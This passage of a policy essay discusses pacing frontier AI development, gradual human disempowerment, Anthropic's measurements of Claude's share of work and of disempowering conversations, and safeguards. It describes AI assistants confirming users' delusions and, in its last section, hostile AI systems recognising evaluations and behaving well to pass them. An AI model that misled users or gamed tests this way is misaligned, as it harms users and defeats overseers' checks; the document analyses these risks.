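A limit also does little if only one company observes it. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic had already called in June for a way, verifiable by every side, to slow or pause development worldwide.

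Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tying the pace of AI development to people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Companies would agree on a series of limits and would not cross each one until they could do this well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but objects to relying on this measure because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while putting more effort into that stage.

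Critics of pacing disagree about what is wrong with it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but wants more regulation. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down, and asks why the industry should police itself. Governments would enforce the November plan, which partly meets Karpf's objection, but Sacks opposes that enforcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

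Industry pressure has already weakened one limit. A draft US order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful new models. After objections from Sacks and others, the signed version allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

Pacing is best suited to the overhunting pattern, and it gives researchers more time to test for hostility. It helps much less with the habitat loss pattern, because employers could go on replacing people with existing models even if every company stopped improving them.

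### A falling human share

A species with an extinction debt can still look healthy. Similarly, the human share of income or decisions could fall past a point of no return while most people still lived well. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such thresholds as an open question. A government therefore can't wait for a known danger level and would have to reserve resources for people while there still seemed to be plenty.

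Whether people could reverse the change matters as much as how much they have handed to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count delegation as disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a town that lets AI run its buses has lost little control if it could hire drivers again next month.

Aligning each AI system with its user may not stop the human share from falling. Suppose 1,000 employers each have an AI adviser that serves them perfectly. Replacing one worker saves an employer $20,000 a year, but the lost wages mean fewer customers, which costs all 1,000 employers $30 each. Every adviser correctly recommends the replacement, because its employer saves $20,000 and loses only $30. When all 1,000 employers follow the advice, 1,000 people lose their jobs, and each employer saves $20,000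 but loses $30,000.

None of the advisers disobeyed or made a mistake, just as San Francisco's builders gave their customers the houses they wanted. More loyal advisers would give the same advice. The employers could avoid the loss only through a law or agreement that bound them all. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want research on how to align whole economies and governments, as well as individual AI systems, with what people want. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

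### Measuring AI's share of decisions

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence in each part of society. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular material AI creates and how many people have close relationships with AI. For the state, they would track AI's role in courts, policy and the security forces, and how complex laws have become, since people can't influence rules they don't understand.

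Such a figure exists for AI research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

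To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, so an AI system graded its own share of the work. The figures also cover only one company, whose staff probably adopt AI faster than almost anyone else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. For now, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, knowledge of AI's role in AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

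Ordinary users don't always delegate more over time. The share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index*. Automated use overtook collaborative use for a while, but Anthropic (2026) found that collaboration had become more common again by November 2025. A single rise in delegation is therefore weak evidence of a lasting loss of human influence.

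### Disempowerment in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues look for disempowerment in individual conversations. They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. If a developer wants to clear a local forest, for example, an AI assistant could disempower a resident by convincing her that the forest is scrubland, pressing her to care less about it, or writing a public comment for her that misstates her view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so relying on satellite navigation does not make a driver disempowered.

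The researchers studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They could rarely see what a user really valued, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases.

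| Type of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

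These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, the AI wrote complete romantic messages and told the user when to send them. Some users later regretted sending such messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

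The researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because rates also rose within those topics. The researchers could not identify the cause, though the people who submit ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in AI.

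Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values and shown signs of regret, but above average when they had acted on false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. A company that trained its AI on instant approval could therefore teach it to mislead people. In a separate test with 360 invented prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to judge responses neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering ones overall.

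The study covers only one company's product. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

 

The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what a user did next, and their figures for actual harm are probably too low. More importantly, the study doesn't measure whether the human share is falling. An accountant whose AI assistant always tells her the truth and respects her values would count as empowered, even if her firm replaced her with it.

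### Safeguards for human influence

Most of the safeguards Kulveit and colleagues propose are meant for the habitat loss pattern. Their list does not include public ownership of AI companies, a common suggestion elsewhere.

| Proposal | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | Companies must open their records | Control may slip away too subtly to detect |
| Require people to make critical decisions | Slower and more expensive decisions | Companies may obey the letter of the rule and let AI decide anyway |
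| Restrict what AI systems can own | Lost trade and investment | Salib and Goldstein want AI property rights, to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Tax AI revenue and share it out | Less investment in AI | People come to depend on the state |
| Public ownership of AI companies | Buying or building the companies | The state gains even more power over citizens |
| Faster and more representative democracy | Time, money and new institutions | Voters remain open to manipulation |

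Safeguards conflict on whether AIs should own property, since banning them from owning it would limit resource capture but could make violent conflict more likely.

Public ownership would give citizens a claim on AI's profits, but not necessarily control over them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but its governor cut the payment by about half in 2016. Kulveit and colleagues' objection to redistribution therefore also applies to public ownership.

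Democratic reform has a similar weakness if AI shapes what voters want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point of disempowerment because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is that social media recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but researchers still dispute the size of those effects.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. They also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and work as fast as other AI systems. In the example of the 1,000 employers, delegates could help if they negotiated a binding agreement, but not if each only advised its own client.

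### Crises that speed up delegation

Hunting and a changing climate may together have wiped out animals that could have survived either alone. For people, the outside shock might be a war, a pandemic or a financial crash, during which governments hand decisions to AI because they have no time to debate. The warning sign is that people don't take those decisions back after the emergency ends.

Suppose a benefits office needs 1,000 staff to process claims without AI, but only 200 with it. If a recession doubles the number of claims, the AI can handle them immediately, but the 200 staff could not take the work back. The office could keep another 300 trained staff who regularly handle cases without AI. At $80,000 each, they would cost $24 million a year. They could not run the full service, but they could deal with urgent cases and train others. In an ordinary year, these extra staff would look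 unnecessary to a finance minister.

Spare capacity also requires variety. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same AI models. If three services each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail in the same year once in a million years on average. If they all relied on one model with the same 1% chance of failing, they would all fail together once in a hundred years.

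The pressure to delegate is probably greatest in war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of human control until they had given up authority. It recommends tracking control over time and making more use of the kinds of thinking people still do better than AI. An army that did so might react more slowly than its enemy, so these safeguards are hard to adopt without an arms-control agreement.

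### Tests for hostility

If AI systems wanted people harmed or gone, reserved land and spare staff would only slow them down. Testing their motives would matter most, but a hostile system would have a reason to pass the tests.

Suppose 1 in 100 new systems is hostile, and a test catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A system that passes then has about a 1 in 940 chance of being hostile. But if hostile systems usually recognise the test and behave well, and the test catches only 10% of them, the chance is about 1 in 105, barely lower than the 1 in 100 without a test. Repeating the test would not help much, because the same systems would recognise it again.

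Evaluators therefore also need to watch what systems do in real work and examine how companies train them. Amodei's plan would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. The drawback for companies is that outsiders learn their secrets. METR's redacted report shows how much a company may still withhold from the public.

Even a perfect test of motives would do nothing to prevent the habitat loss pattern. All 1,000 of the employers' advisers would pass it, because none of them wished anyone harm.
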